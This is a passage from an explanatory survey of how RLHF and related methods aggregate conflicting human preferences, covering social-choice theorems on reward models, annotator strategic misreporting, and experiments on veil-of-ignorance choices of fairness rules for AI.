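All of these rules take the groups' utilities as given. If the utilities represent preferences, a group's score may be low because it wants something it should not get. Suppose some users dislike any answer that treats a religious minority with respect. A respectful model then serves them badly, and maximin may give them priority over everyone else. The Pareto criterion does not filter out such preferences either. A policy that demeans the minority can lie on the Pareto front because the users who enjoy it would lose from any change. Harsanyi wrote of giving equal weight to people's "legitimate interests", which presupposes a way to set the illegitimate ones aside. Rawls built one into the original position, where people who do not know their own race would never propose a racist principle.

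Preferences can also be too modest. People who have long had poor service may come to expect little and rate a mediocre answer highly. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. They can have the same effect as adding 4 to all of group 2's utilities in the example. Group 2 then appears better off than it is, and maximin, which is meant to protect the worst-off, selects B instead of C even though B serves group 2 less well. Using primary goods avoids much of this problem because a person's income or opportunities do not grow when their expectations fall.

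In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel applies these distinctions to AI, separating alignment with what people instruct, intend or prefer from alignment with their interests or with values. He argues that, because people hold different moral beliefs, the task is to identify fair principles they can endorse despite their differences, rather than the one true morality. He considers several methods for this, including a veil of ignorance and social choice procedures. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that AI now shapes parts of the basic structure, so egalitarian norms of justice apply to it there, including particular attention to its effects on the worst-off.

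This narrows the gap between Rawls's theory and model training, but only for some systems. The difference principle applies much more strongly to a model that helps decide who receives public benefits than to one that writes jokes. This also suggests a different measure. In the Pell Grant case, the relevant outcome is whether low-income students can afford college, which a developer would have to measure separately from their ratings of the chatbot's answers.

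## What comparison data can support

The rules in the previous section start from a list of group utilities. A developer who trains on human feedback has only records of which of two answers a person preferred, often with one comparison per person and no measure of how strongly they preferred it. Several theorems establish what a developer can recover from such records. Training can violate even the Pareto criterion, and maximin requires information that single comparisons do not contain.

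### The ranking that pooling produces

Suppose that a developer has unlimited comparisons for one prompt, and that the reward model can give every answer its own score. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, and let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer draws answers to compare. The Borda score of an answer, named after the same Borda who helped to found social choice theory, is its chance of beating a randomly drawn rival:

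$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers in exactly this order. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments in the 1920s and give a short proof.

1. The fitted scores $r$ minimise the average of $-P(y \succ z)\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$ over pairs drawn from $D$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $r(y)$ is $D(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big]$.
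2. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so $B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$.
3. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer. A higher Borda score therefore means a higher reward, and the reverse.

Suppose that 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, but everyone prefers B to C, while only 60% prefer A to C. If the developer samples the three answers equally often, B therefore has the highest Borda score. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda favours broad acceptability and tends to select compromises. That helps the minority here, but with only two answers Borda picks the majority's choice.

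The result also depends on which answers the developer compares. In this example, B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. A language model that produces many paraphrases of C could change the order of A and B even if people's preferences stayed the same. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone must first decide how to measure similarity. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats both the choice of answers and the instructions to annotators as part of "ballot design".

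### Reversing a unanimous preference

When each answer's score can be set independently, fitting respects unanimity. If everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$ and ranks answers consistently, anyone who prefers $y'$ to a third answer also prefers $y$ to it, so $y$ does at least as well as $y'$ against every other answer. Real reward models can't set each score independently, because they must also score answers that nobody has compared. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this restriction can make fitting violate unanimity.

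Ge and colleagues study linear reward models, which describe each answer by a list of numerical features and score it by a weighted sum of them. In practice, a pretrained language model can supply the features while training fits only the weights. They assume that each annotator also ranks answers by a weighted sum of these features, but with their own weights. For the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses, they construct cases in which every annotator prefers one answer to another, but the fitted model scores the other higher.

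Their construction uses two features and two groups. The first group's weights are (1, 1) and the second's are (−1, 0). Three answers have these features and utilities:

| Answer | Features | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The groups rank the answers in opposite orders. If the first group supplies three quarters of the data, the best-fitting weights are about (0.76, 0). The second feature gets no weight because evenly spaced scores fit these comparisons best, and the first feature alone produces them. If we then add a near-copy of each answer, with the copy of c at (−0.01, 0.02), both groups value this copy at 0.01 and prefer it to c. The fitted weights barely change because the other comparisons dominate the loss. These weights give the copy a score just below zero, so the model ranks c above its copy even though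 every annotator prefers the copy.

A loss of 0.01 is trivial, but the model applies the same weights to answers outside the training data. An unseen answer at (−5, 10) would be worth 5 to each group, more than either group gets from any of the three original answers. The fitted model would give it the lowest score, and RLHF would train the policy away from it.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why shared weights cause the reversal. When people disagree about a pair of answers, some comparisons push the two scores apart and others push them together, so the loss penalises large gaps. The effect resembles a limit on the total size of the weights. Under this limit, frequent comparisons and those between very different answers have the most influence on the weights, while a unanimous preference between two similar answers has little.

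An explicit limit on a reward model's weights can reverse a preference even with one annotator. Suppose an annotator with weights (0.5, 1) assigns values of 0.5, 0 and 0.05 to answers with features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). If the reward model's weights must have length 1, the best fit is about (0.998, 0.056), which ranks the third answer below the second, although the annotator prefers the third.

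More flexible reward models have the same problem. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the annotators linear but let the reward be a polynomial of any fixed degree $d$. They place $d(d+1)+2$ answers so that fitting the disputed comparisons well forces the polynomial to reverse the only undisputed one. A similar construction works for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on the parameters. Both constructions use more answers as the model grows. They establish that no fixed model size is safe on all datasets, but not that a large reward model will fail on a particular one. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

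A different rule can restore unanimity. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers only the answers that a linear model could place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that wins the most majority contests. The developer must know which preferences are unanimous, because every linear rule based on majority verdicts alone fails unanimity, as Ge and colleagues also prove. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports that another algorithm for linear rewards produces fewer violations than Bradley-Terry fitting.

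Hollender and Kraiczy instead keep the standard loss and change the data. If comparisons cover every direction in feature space uniformly and all have the same length, a fitted linear model never reverses a unanimous preference, as long as at least two annotators' preferences point in different directions. With such data, each annotator's loss for a weight vector of fixed length depends only on the angle between that vector and the annotator's direction of preference. If the vector reverses a unanimous preference, turning it towards what everyone prefers reduces its angle to every annotator's direction and so lowers the loss. A developer can easily rescale comparisons to equal length, but covering every direction is much harder when answers have thousands of features.

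Neither paper measures how often such reversals occur in deployed reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy note that full agreement is unlikely with many raters, and consider the Pareto axiom more relevant when a few written principles replace voters. A reward model that violates the axiom might then prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic. The situation is similar when a developer treats five user groups as the parties, since five groups will all agree far more often than five thousand individuals.

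### Populations that give the same data

Maximin depends on how badly the worst-served people fare, which cannot be determined from single comparisons. Suppose one answer is worth 5 to everyone. In one population, a second answer is also worth 5 to everyone. In another, the second answer is worth 9 to half the people and 1 to the rest. If people with no preference choose at random, each answer wins about half the comparisons in both populations. Yet maximin scores the answers equally in the first population and strongly favours the first answer in the second, where the lowest values are 5 and 1.

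Under the Bradley-Terry model, indifferent people choose each answer half the time. In the divided population, one half chooses the second answer 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, which also averages to 50%. If each person makes one comparison, the two populations produce data with the same distribution, however many people take part, so no method can apply maximin correctly to both. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related result for M-estimators, a broad class of methods that fit parameters by minimising an average loss. Without information about annotators, no such method can consistently estimate how much users' reward gaps vary.

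A second comparison from each person would distinguish the populations. If people's choices were independent given their preferences, indifferent people would answer a repeated question the same way 50% of the time, and people in the divided population would do so 96% of the time. But people remember their first answer, so a developer would have to ask about related pairs instead.

A group label can also replace the second comparison. A developer who knows which half each person belongs to can see the 98% and 2% immediately. Fitting a reward model to each group therefore makes maximin possible, but only if the labels separate the people who disagree. If each labelled group is divided, its average again looks like indifference.

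Halpern and colleagues describe two results showing that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of preference types, which allows a developer to optimise any welfare function. Both results assume that preferences are linear in known features. Chidambaram and colleagues also assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, while a 2026 paper by Ge and others assumes that people always choose the answer they prefer. The scale and zero point that maximin uses to compare people still come from the model's assumptions.

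Without that structure, no fixed number of repeated comparisons per person is enough to determine which of two answers has the higher average utility. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs, for any number $d$ of comparisons per person, two populations that produce the same data but have opposite rankings of two answers by average utility. If someone chooses the first answer with probability $p$, the probability of any sequence of $d$ choices is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $d$. The data therefore reveal only the population averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^d$. These do not determine the average utility gap, which is the population average of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

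Asking people to choose the best of three answers provides information that pairwise comparisons leave out. According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and others prove that these choices identify people's utilities almost completely under suitable structural conditions.

| Population | Each pair | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| All six rankings of A, B, C equally common | 50% each | A, B and C: a third each |
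| Half rank A, B, C; half rank C, B, A | 50% each | A and C: half each; B: never |

The two populations have identical pairwise shares, but in the second, B is a compromise that nobody ranks first. The form of the question also matters when people have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that disagreement may reflect lasting differences between people, indifference hidden by a forced choice, or both. Allowing people to answer "no preference" would help separate indifference from lasting differences. Halpern and colleagues mention response times as another source of information, because the time someone takes to choose can indicate how strong the preference is.

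With full rankings, a developer can fit the voting rule to the welfare function, at least on average. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) assumes that voters draw their utilities independently from the same distribution and that no option is favored in advance. For utilitarian and Nash welfare, the best rule in large populations gives points according to rank. With three answers and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give first, second and third place 1, 1/2 and 0 points for utilitarian welfare, which is Borda again, and 1, 2/3 and 0 for Nash welfare. For the minimum, the points are 1, 1 and 0, so the answer that the fewest people rank last wins. These results do not carry over directly to a population divided into groups, because independent draws from one distribution exclude blocs of people who want the same thing.

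### Nash learning and the loss of average utility

Since comparisons do not determine average utility, even a developer who rejects maximin may choose the wrong policy. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost. They define a method's distortion as the average utility of the best available policy divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss. They scale utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a person prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y)-u(z))\big)$. The higher $\eta$ is, the more reliably people choose the answer they like better.

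Some distortion is unavoidable with one comparison per person. Gölz and colleagues prove it with a population like the one in the Pell Grant case. Let $\eta = 5$. A fifth of the people get a utility of 1 from a special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining four fifths get 0.1 from every other answer and nothing from the special one. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2, against 0.08 for the others. But it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, since the minority nearly always chooses it and the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time. All other pairs split evenly too. With many answers to choose from, no method can do much better than guess which one is special. In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

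$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is about 2.5 for $\eta = 5$ and close to $\eta/2$ for larger values. Collecting more comparisons per person doesn't lower the bound for RLHF, which ignores who made which comparison.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this bound. Instead of fitting a reward model, it treats training as a game between policies. Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that a random person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. NLHF looks for

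$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the solution for a single prompt is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If one answer beats each of the others by majority, it gets all the probability. If the majorities instead form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the rule spreads probability over several answers.

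The maximin in Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) takes the minimum over rival policies, whereas Rawlsian maximin takes it over groups of people. Suppose that 80% of users want one answer, 20% want another, and both groups have the same amount at stake. The first answer wins 80% of comparisons, so NLHF always gives it. Maximin over the two groups would give each answer half the time.

NLHF limits the loss of average utility because no rival beats its policy more than half the time, and the rivals include the policy $\pi^{\text{best}}$ with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues turn this into a statement about utility by bounding the curved choice probability with a straight line. For utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

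$$\sigma(\eta(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,(L\,u - \ell\,v), \qquad L = \tfrac14, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\frac12}{\eta}.$$

Averaging over people and answers gives $0 \le L\,\bar U(\pi^*) - \ell\,\bar U(\pi^{\text{best}})$, where $\bar U$ is average utility. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most $L/\ell$ times that of $\pi^*$, and this factor equals the lower bound above. The argument also holds when both policies must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the starting model.

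RLHF has weaker guarantees.

| Method | No limit on drift | Limited drift from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | about $\eta/2$ | about $\eta/2$ |
| NLHF | about $\eta/2$ | about $\eta/2$ |
| RLHF | at least about $\eta$, at most of order $\eta^2$ | at least exponential in $\eta$; unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |

The exponential case involves three answers, a, b and c. With $\eta = 10$, nearly everyone values them at 0.1, 0 and 1 respectively, while two people in 10,000 value b at 1 and a and c at 0. Almost all comparisons involve c, which nearly always wins. The few people who value b choose it over c, so b loses to c slightly less often than a does and gets a higher reward than a. The starting model hardly ever produces c, and the limit on drift prevents training from changing that. RLHF therefore shifts the model from a to b,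 and average utility is about 500 times lower than it could have been.

The example requires a large mismatch between the answers people compare and those the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues returned to the question in a 2026 paper subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

All of these guarantees concern average utility. In the 80–20 case, NLHF chooses the policy with the highest average, even though a fifth of the users get nothing. Low distortion gives a developer who already accepts the utilitarian rule a reason to prefer NLHF, but it doesn't help protect the worst-off users.

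### Learning group utilities and population shares

In *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) prove bounds on how many comparisons a developer needs for Nash, utilitarian and leximin objectives when each comparison is labelled with the party that made it. Their method learns a separate reward for each party while sharing information between them. They find that learning for several parties takes more data than learning for one. They also cover preferences that no reward function can represent, using a cautious version of the idea behind maximal lotteries.

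Maximin is particularly sensitive to small samples because the lowest estimate tends to be one that is too low by chance. Suppose 20 groups are equally satisfied and each prefers the new model to the old one in half of all comparisons. With 100 comparisons per group, the lowest observed rate will typically be about 41%. A developer who took the estimates at face value would train for a group that is no worse off than the others. With 10,000 comparisons per group, the lowest rate would typically be about 49%.

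*Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another approach, which gives each group of like-minded people influence in proportion to its size and doesn't require group labels. The method uses pairwise data to infer which population shares are possible. The share of people who rank an answer first cannot exceed its lowest win rate against any rival, because those people prefer it to every rival. In the earlier example with 60% ranking A, B, C and 40% ranking B, C, A, the limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C. These add up to 100%, so they must be the true shares, and a proportional policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%.

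Pairwise data often leave the shares uncertain. In the table of populations with identical pairwise results, the limit on each answer's share is 50% in both, although a third of people in one population and nobody in the other favour B most. Kim and colleagues therefore guarantee only approximate proportionality. Their policy also satisfies the Pareto criterion, and an adjustable setting moves it towards any answer that beats all others by majority.

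A proportional policy lies between majority rule and maximin. A group that makes up 5% of users gets its favourite answer about 5% of the time, whereas it would never get it under majority rule and might get it half the time under maximin. The policy resembles random dictatorship, in which a randomly drawn person decides. Proportionality suits questions with several acceptable answers better than medical questions, where users need the right answer every time.

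### Gaining by misreporting

The results so far assume that people report their preferences honestly. In the four-policy example from the first section, suppose the developer measures utilities from a benchmark answer worth 0 to both groups. The utilitarian rule selects A, which gives group 2 a utility of 2. If group 2 exaggerates the strength of its preferences in comparisons enough to triple its fitted utilities, the rule selects C instead, which gives group 2 an actual utility of 5.

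Under maximin, a group can gain by appearing worse off than it is, rather than by exaggerating its preferences as it would under the sum. Maximin selects C, which gives group 1 a utility of 5. If group 1 answers less decisively and its fitted utilities halve, the minimums become 2 for A, 3.5 for B, 2.5 for C and 2 for D. The developer then selects B, which gives group 1 a true utility of 7.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that existing RLHF methods are open to manipulation and that one strategic person among $k$ can be enough to produce a badly misaligned policy. They also prove that any method that removes every incentive to lie can perform $k$ times worse than the optimal policy. They propose using a cautious median of people's estimated reward parameters instead of an average, because one person's exaggeration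 hardly moves a median. With suitable data, both the gain from lying and the loss in performance shrink as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. Kim and colleagues instead limit what a group can gain by manipulation according to its share of the population.

Protections against exaggerated reports can conflict with maximin. A median limits the effect of extreme reports even when they are honest, so a minority with unusual needs loses influence along with people who exaggerate. A developer who wants to prioritize the worst-off therefore has reason to check a group's claim against evidence it can't easily alter, such as whether its members complete the task they came for.

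## Experiments on which rule people choose

Comparisons between answers show what people want for themselves, but not how they think a developer should settle conflicts between groups. Researchers can ask about that directly, and they have a reason to, because Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose without knowing their own position. Rawls predicted maximin, and Harsanyi predicted the highest average. In the best-known experiments, most groups instead chose to maximise the average after guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Later experiments, including one about an AI assistant, found more support for putting the worst-off first, but participants chose from different options than in the earlier ones.

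### Groups that chose a guaranteed floor

*Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tests two of Rawls's predictions: that people behind a veil of ignorance would agree unanimously, and that they would agree on the difference principle. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) pools the early experiments with later ones, for a total of 98 at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw.

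Groups of five students read about four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average subject to a floor, or maximise the average subject to a limit on the gap between richest and poorest. Anyone who wanted a floor or a limit had to name the amount. The students had to pass a test on the principles before continuing, and in most versions they then practised with small sums of real money. Each group then discussed the choice, for about 25 minutes on average, and could propose other principles. In most versions a principle needed a unanimous vote by secret ballot. The experimenters then picked an income distribution that fitted the principle and assigned each student to an income class at random. If the group failed to agree, the experimenters picked any distribution at random.

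One practice problem offered four distributions of yearly household income across five classes, from poorest to richest. The last column shows the average income if the classes are equally large.

| Distribution | Poorest | Second | Third | Fourth | Richest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $13,000 | $24,000 | $27,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
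| 3 | $14,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 | $24,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $16,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

Maximizing the average selects distribution 1, a gap limit of $15,000 selects distribution 2, a floor of $14,000 selects distribution 3, and maximin selects distribution 4. Compared with distribution 3, distribution 4 gives the poorest class $1,000 more and the richest class $10,000 less.

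Of the 81 groups that settled on a principle, 63 chose a floor, ten the highest average, seven a gap limit and one maximin. Every North American group that needed unanimity reached it. Seven Polish groups did not, but in Poland the experimenters called for a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first impasse.

The students' discussions help explain the result. Most groups wanted nobody to go without food or housing, but they also thought that high earners deserved their money and that a generous floor would weaken the incentive to work. One student wanted to be rich without "the feeling that there are people hungry". Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who compared a floor to fire insurance. People insure their houses to rule out a calamity, but that doesn't mean they would pay any price to make their worst outcome slightly better. A floor gives the worst-off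 absolute priority up to a certain level and none above it.

One objection to these experiments is that a few dollars cannot stand in for a lifetime's income. Rawls defended maximin for choices whose worst outcomes people could hardly accept, and no laboratory can impose such outcomes. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to make the bad outcomes feel worse by widening the spread of practice incomes and by giving students a $40 credit from which they could only lose. In another version, they removed all mention of justice. None of these changes significantly affected the size of the floor that groups chose. But each comparison had only three to seven groups on either side, so a sizeable effect could have gone undetected.

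The results were similar across countries. Of the 12 Polish groups that agreed, nine chose a floor, two a gap limit and one the highest average. *Experimental Testing of the Rawlsian Difference Principle* (2014), a blog essay on this research, reports the same pattern among students in Japan and the Philippines. It also notes that Rawls later accepted that a liberal theory of justice could reasonably replace the difference principle with a guaranteed adequate minimum, although he still preferred his own view.

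The veil seems to have led groups to agree on the kind of rule, but they agreed much less about how high the floor should be. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the North American sites, just above the poverty line of roughly $10,000 that the experimenters had in mind, and about $19,700 in Poland. Individual groups chose floors from $2,000 to $24,000. Location and the students' attitudes to redistribution together explained 57% of this variation. The students' backgrounds did not predict which principle a group chose.

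The floor rule's choice depends on how high the floor is. Among the four policies from the first section, a floor of 2 selects A, a floor of 4 selects B and a floor of 5 selects C, so the floor rule can reproduce the choice of any rule discussed there. One student noted that a very high floor was "kind of like maximizing the floor". At any level, the rule never selects a dominated policy, because any policy that dominates one meeting the floor also meets it and has a higher sum. A gap limit, however, can select a dominated policy. If the improved policy E (9, 5) is available and the gap may not exceed 3, the limit rules out E and selects B (7, 4), which is worse for both groups.

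A developer who wanted to copy the students' rule would also need a meaningful unit for the floor. People know roughly what $10,000 buys, but reward scores have no natural zero, so the developer would have to set the floor in terms of something observable, such as a group's task completion rate.

### Choosing for other people

People behind a veil choose partly for themselves, so their choices mix views about fairness with attitudes to risk. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, took away the personal stake. They asked Americans recruited online to imagine managing a hotel and serving one drink to two guests, who had reported how much they would enjoy each of four options. Each participant made 20 such choices. One of the tables contained these numbers:

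| Drink | The two guests' enjoyment | Sum | Minimum | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 and 4 | 7 | 3 | Least inequality |
| Second | 5 and 8 | 13 | 5 | Maximin |
| Third | 4 and 11 | 15 | 4 | Highest sum |
| Fourth | 12 and 2 | 14 | 2 | Highest single score |

Four of the 20 tables separated all the rules in this way. In another four, every drink had the same sum, so someone who cared only about the total had no reason to prefer one. Four more kept the minimum constant, and the remaining eight were random. Because a single choice often fits several rules, Gates and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices. The model gives the rules weights that add up to 1 and predicts that people will choose drinks with higher weighted scores more often.

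Maximin fitted most people best, whoever served the drink.

| Situation | Participants | Maximin | Highest sum | Highest single score | Least inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 36 | 83% | 3% | 8% | 6% |
| Robot manager | 35 | 63% | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| Robot serving friends | 35 | 83% | 9% | 9% | 0% |
| Robot serving strangers | 34 | 71% | 6% | 18% | 6% |
| Participant is one of the guests | 33 | 48% | 18% | 27% | 6% |

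In the last situation, participants did not know which of the two guests they were. They mentioned fairness less when explaining their choices and reasoned more as if they were gambling. Some thought one of the guests might as well be very happy, while others wanted a safe option. When Gates and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to everyone's choices, maximin got all the weight in the first four situations, but in the last it got 0.52 and the sum got 0.48. If this shift is real, people take more chances with their own drink than with other people's. But the differences between the five situations were not statistically significant (p = .88), and participants' choices did not affect their payouts.

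A second experiment bears on whether maximin should apply to each answer or to a user's average over many answers. Participants served the same two guests two or three drinks in a row. Serving the second drink twice gives the guests totals of 10 and 16. Serving the third and then the fourth gives them 16 and 13, which is better for the worse-off guest overall, although each of these drinks has a lower minimum than the second. When Gates and colleagues analysed the totals, maximin best described 87% of people who served two drinks and 71% of those who served three. It fitted their separate choices less well. This gives some support to measuring a group's utility as an average, at least when the stakes are low and the same guests are served each time.

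Few participants' choices fitted the least-inequality rule, which in the example selects a drink that is worse for both guests than the second drink. Levelling down seems to have little appeal when people can easily see that it leaves everyone worse off, but it may appeal more in complicated tasks. In an experiment by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe, participants who divided several goods among three people chose a division worth 45 to each over one worth 48, 60 and 52. Gates and colleagues suspect this was partly because the values were hard to add up.

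Their task had only two recipients, and the trade-offs were mostly moderate, such as (5, 5) against (4, 8). They propose making the trade-offs gradually more extreme to find out when people switch rules. Until someone does that, we can't tell from the results whether people would still use maximin in Harsanyi's cases, where a tiny gain for one person means large losses for others.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

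Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, applied the veil to AI in five online studies of 2,508 people in the UK. Google DeepMind (2023), where most of the team worked, presented the veil as a way to choose principles for AI when people do not share a set of values.

Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees in separate fields, some much denser than others. The other three members were computer programs, although in four of the studies participants believed they were people. Participants chose one of two principles for an AI assistant that could add to the harvest. The assistant would either help the most disadvantaged members or collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields. Participants expected a bonus that grew with the harvest in their own field. Some learned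 which field they had before they chose, and others only afterwards.

A majority of participants behind the veil told the assistant to help the worst-off. In every study except the last, they did so more often than participants who knew their position. The odds ratios below compare the two conditions. An odds ratio of 2.6, for example, would raise a 40% share to about 63%.

| Study | Participants | Version | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off |
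|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Described harvest | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Same, with a larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Other members openly bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant difference |

The two large studies probably best indicate the size of the effect, since the estimate from the first study could plausibly lie anywhere between 2.7 and 37.6. The fifth study showed participants the same charts of outcomes but left out the verbal descriptions. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people need a verbal description of a principle to reason morally about it. The word "disadvantaged" in the original description may also have nudged participants towards helping.

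After the harvest, participants explained their choice, and raters who did not know their condition noted any mention of fairness or equality. In the first study, such mentions accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, against 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political orientation. Weidinger and colleagues infer that the veil works mainly by prompting people to think about fairness. However, the comparison is biased towards that conclusion, because people gave their reasons after choosing, and anyone who has just helped the worst-off is likely to call it fair. A general question about risk has no such link to the choice. In the fourth study, people still favoured the worst-off when the only others who could benefit were bots, which further complicates the fairness explanation.

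The researchers then moved each participant to a random field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The most informative cases are people whose first principle had helped them but would no longer do so. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept that choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had first chosen the largest harvest, only 29% and 33%, respectively, kept that choice. Choices made behind the veil were also more stable in the first and third studies, but not significantly more stable in the last two.

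Some of this gap must come from differences in who first chose to help the worst-off. Many people who knew they had a poor field presumably did so because it benefited them, so it is unsurprising that they changed their minds when given a rich one. The extra round was also hypothetical, and everybody received the full bonus, so nobody gave up money for the principle.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Who decides | People affected | Was a floor on offer? | Most common choice |
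|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frohlich and Oppenheimer | Five students together | Five | Yes | Highest average with a floor |
| Gates and colleagues | One person | Two | No | Maximin |
| Weidinger and colleagues | One person | Four | No | Help the worst-off |

Much of the apparent conflict between the experiments comes from the options they offered. Someone who wants a guaranteed minimum can't choose one when the only options are helping the worst-off and collecting the most trees, and will probably choose to help the worst-off. Of the 81 groups that could also choose a floor, only 11 chose maximin or the highest average. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing mixed principles like the floor for AI. Their result is good evidence that people will give up some of the total to help the worst-off, but it doesn't show that they want to give the worst-off absolute priority, as maximin does. In the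 real-time version, the assistant helped the two poorer fields, not only the poorest.

The rule people choose also depends on whether the goods meet needs or tastes. Gates and colleagues discuss a 1984 experiment by Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel, who asked people to divide fruit between two recipients. 82% of respondents chose the maximin division when the recipients needed the fruit for their health. When the recipients only had different tastes, 28% chose maximin and 35% chose the highest sum. Preference data for language models mostly record tastes, so results about need may not apply to them.

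Which rule people choose may also depend on whom the decision affects and who is deciding. According to Weidinger and colleagues, Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch found in 2010 that people behind a veil of ignorance gave the worst-off more priority when the decision affected others than when it affected only themselves. In another experiment, where the decision-maker's own payoff was fixed, participants often chose the option with the highest total payoff, but that option lost much of its support when other researchers repeated the experiment with people from outside economics.

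None of the three main experiments involved more than five people at a time. In a group of two, the worse-off person is half the group, and only one other person has to give something up to help. A developer with a thousand user groups may have to impose a small loss on 999 of them to help the worst-off one, and these experiments are little evidence of whether people would accept that. *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (PsyPost, 2023) reports that the researchers who ran the AI study would like to see it repeated with other uses of AI and in a wider range of cultures.

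### What a majority's choice can justify

Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that if a principle is fair because impartial people would agree on it, and the laboratory makes people impartial enough, then the principle they agree on there has some claim to be fair. The second condition is the weak point, because students behind the laboratory veil still know their talents, prospects and politics, and the floors they set reflected at least their politics. A defender of maximin can also reply that people may agree on a principle for bad reasons. Weidinger and colleagues make the more modest claim that their own results can inform a moral debate but not settle it.

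Even on that modest view, most of the experimental evidence is against a developer who justifies maximising average reward by saying that people want it, or who claims that people prefer strict maximin to a guaranteed floor. Agreement on a rule also has practical value, because users are more likely to put up with an answer they dislike if they accept the rule behind it.

However, a majority vote on the rule cannot settle whose preferences should count, because it already gives everyone one vote and lets the larger side win. If the worst-served group makes up 5% of users, the other 95% can vote for a floor too low to help it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's unanimity requirement gave each student a veto, which protects minorities much better. But it worked with groups of five and would be hard to extend to millions of users. A developer could instead let people vote on the type of rule and use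 evidence of what each group needs to set the floor.

People can endorse a principle without endorsing everything a model does when applying it. Weidinger and colleagues excluded about 400 participants who misunderstood how the principles worked, even though there were only two principles and four fields. The consequences of a rule for training a language model are far harder to foresee. Voters would need to see answers from models trained under each rule, including the answers the losing groups would get, before a developer treats their vote as consent.

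## Worst-case and Pareto objectives in federated learning

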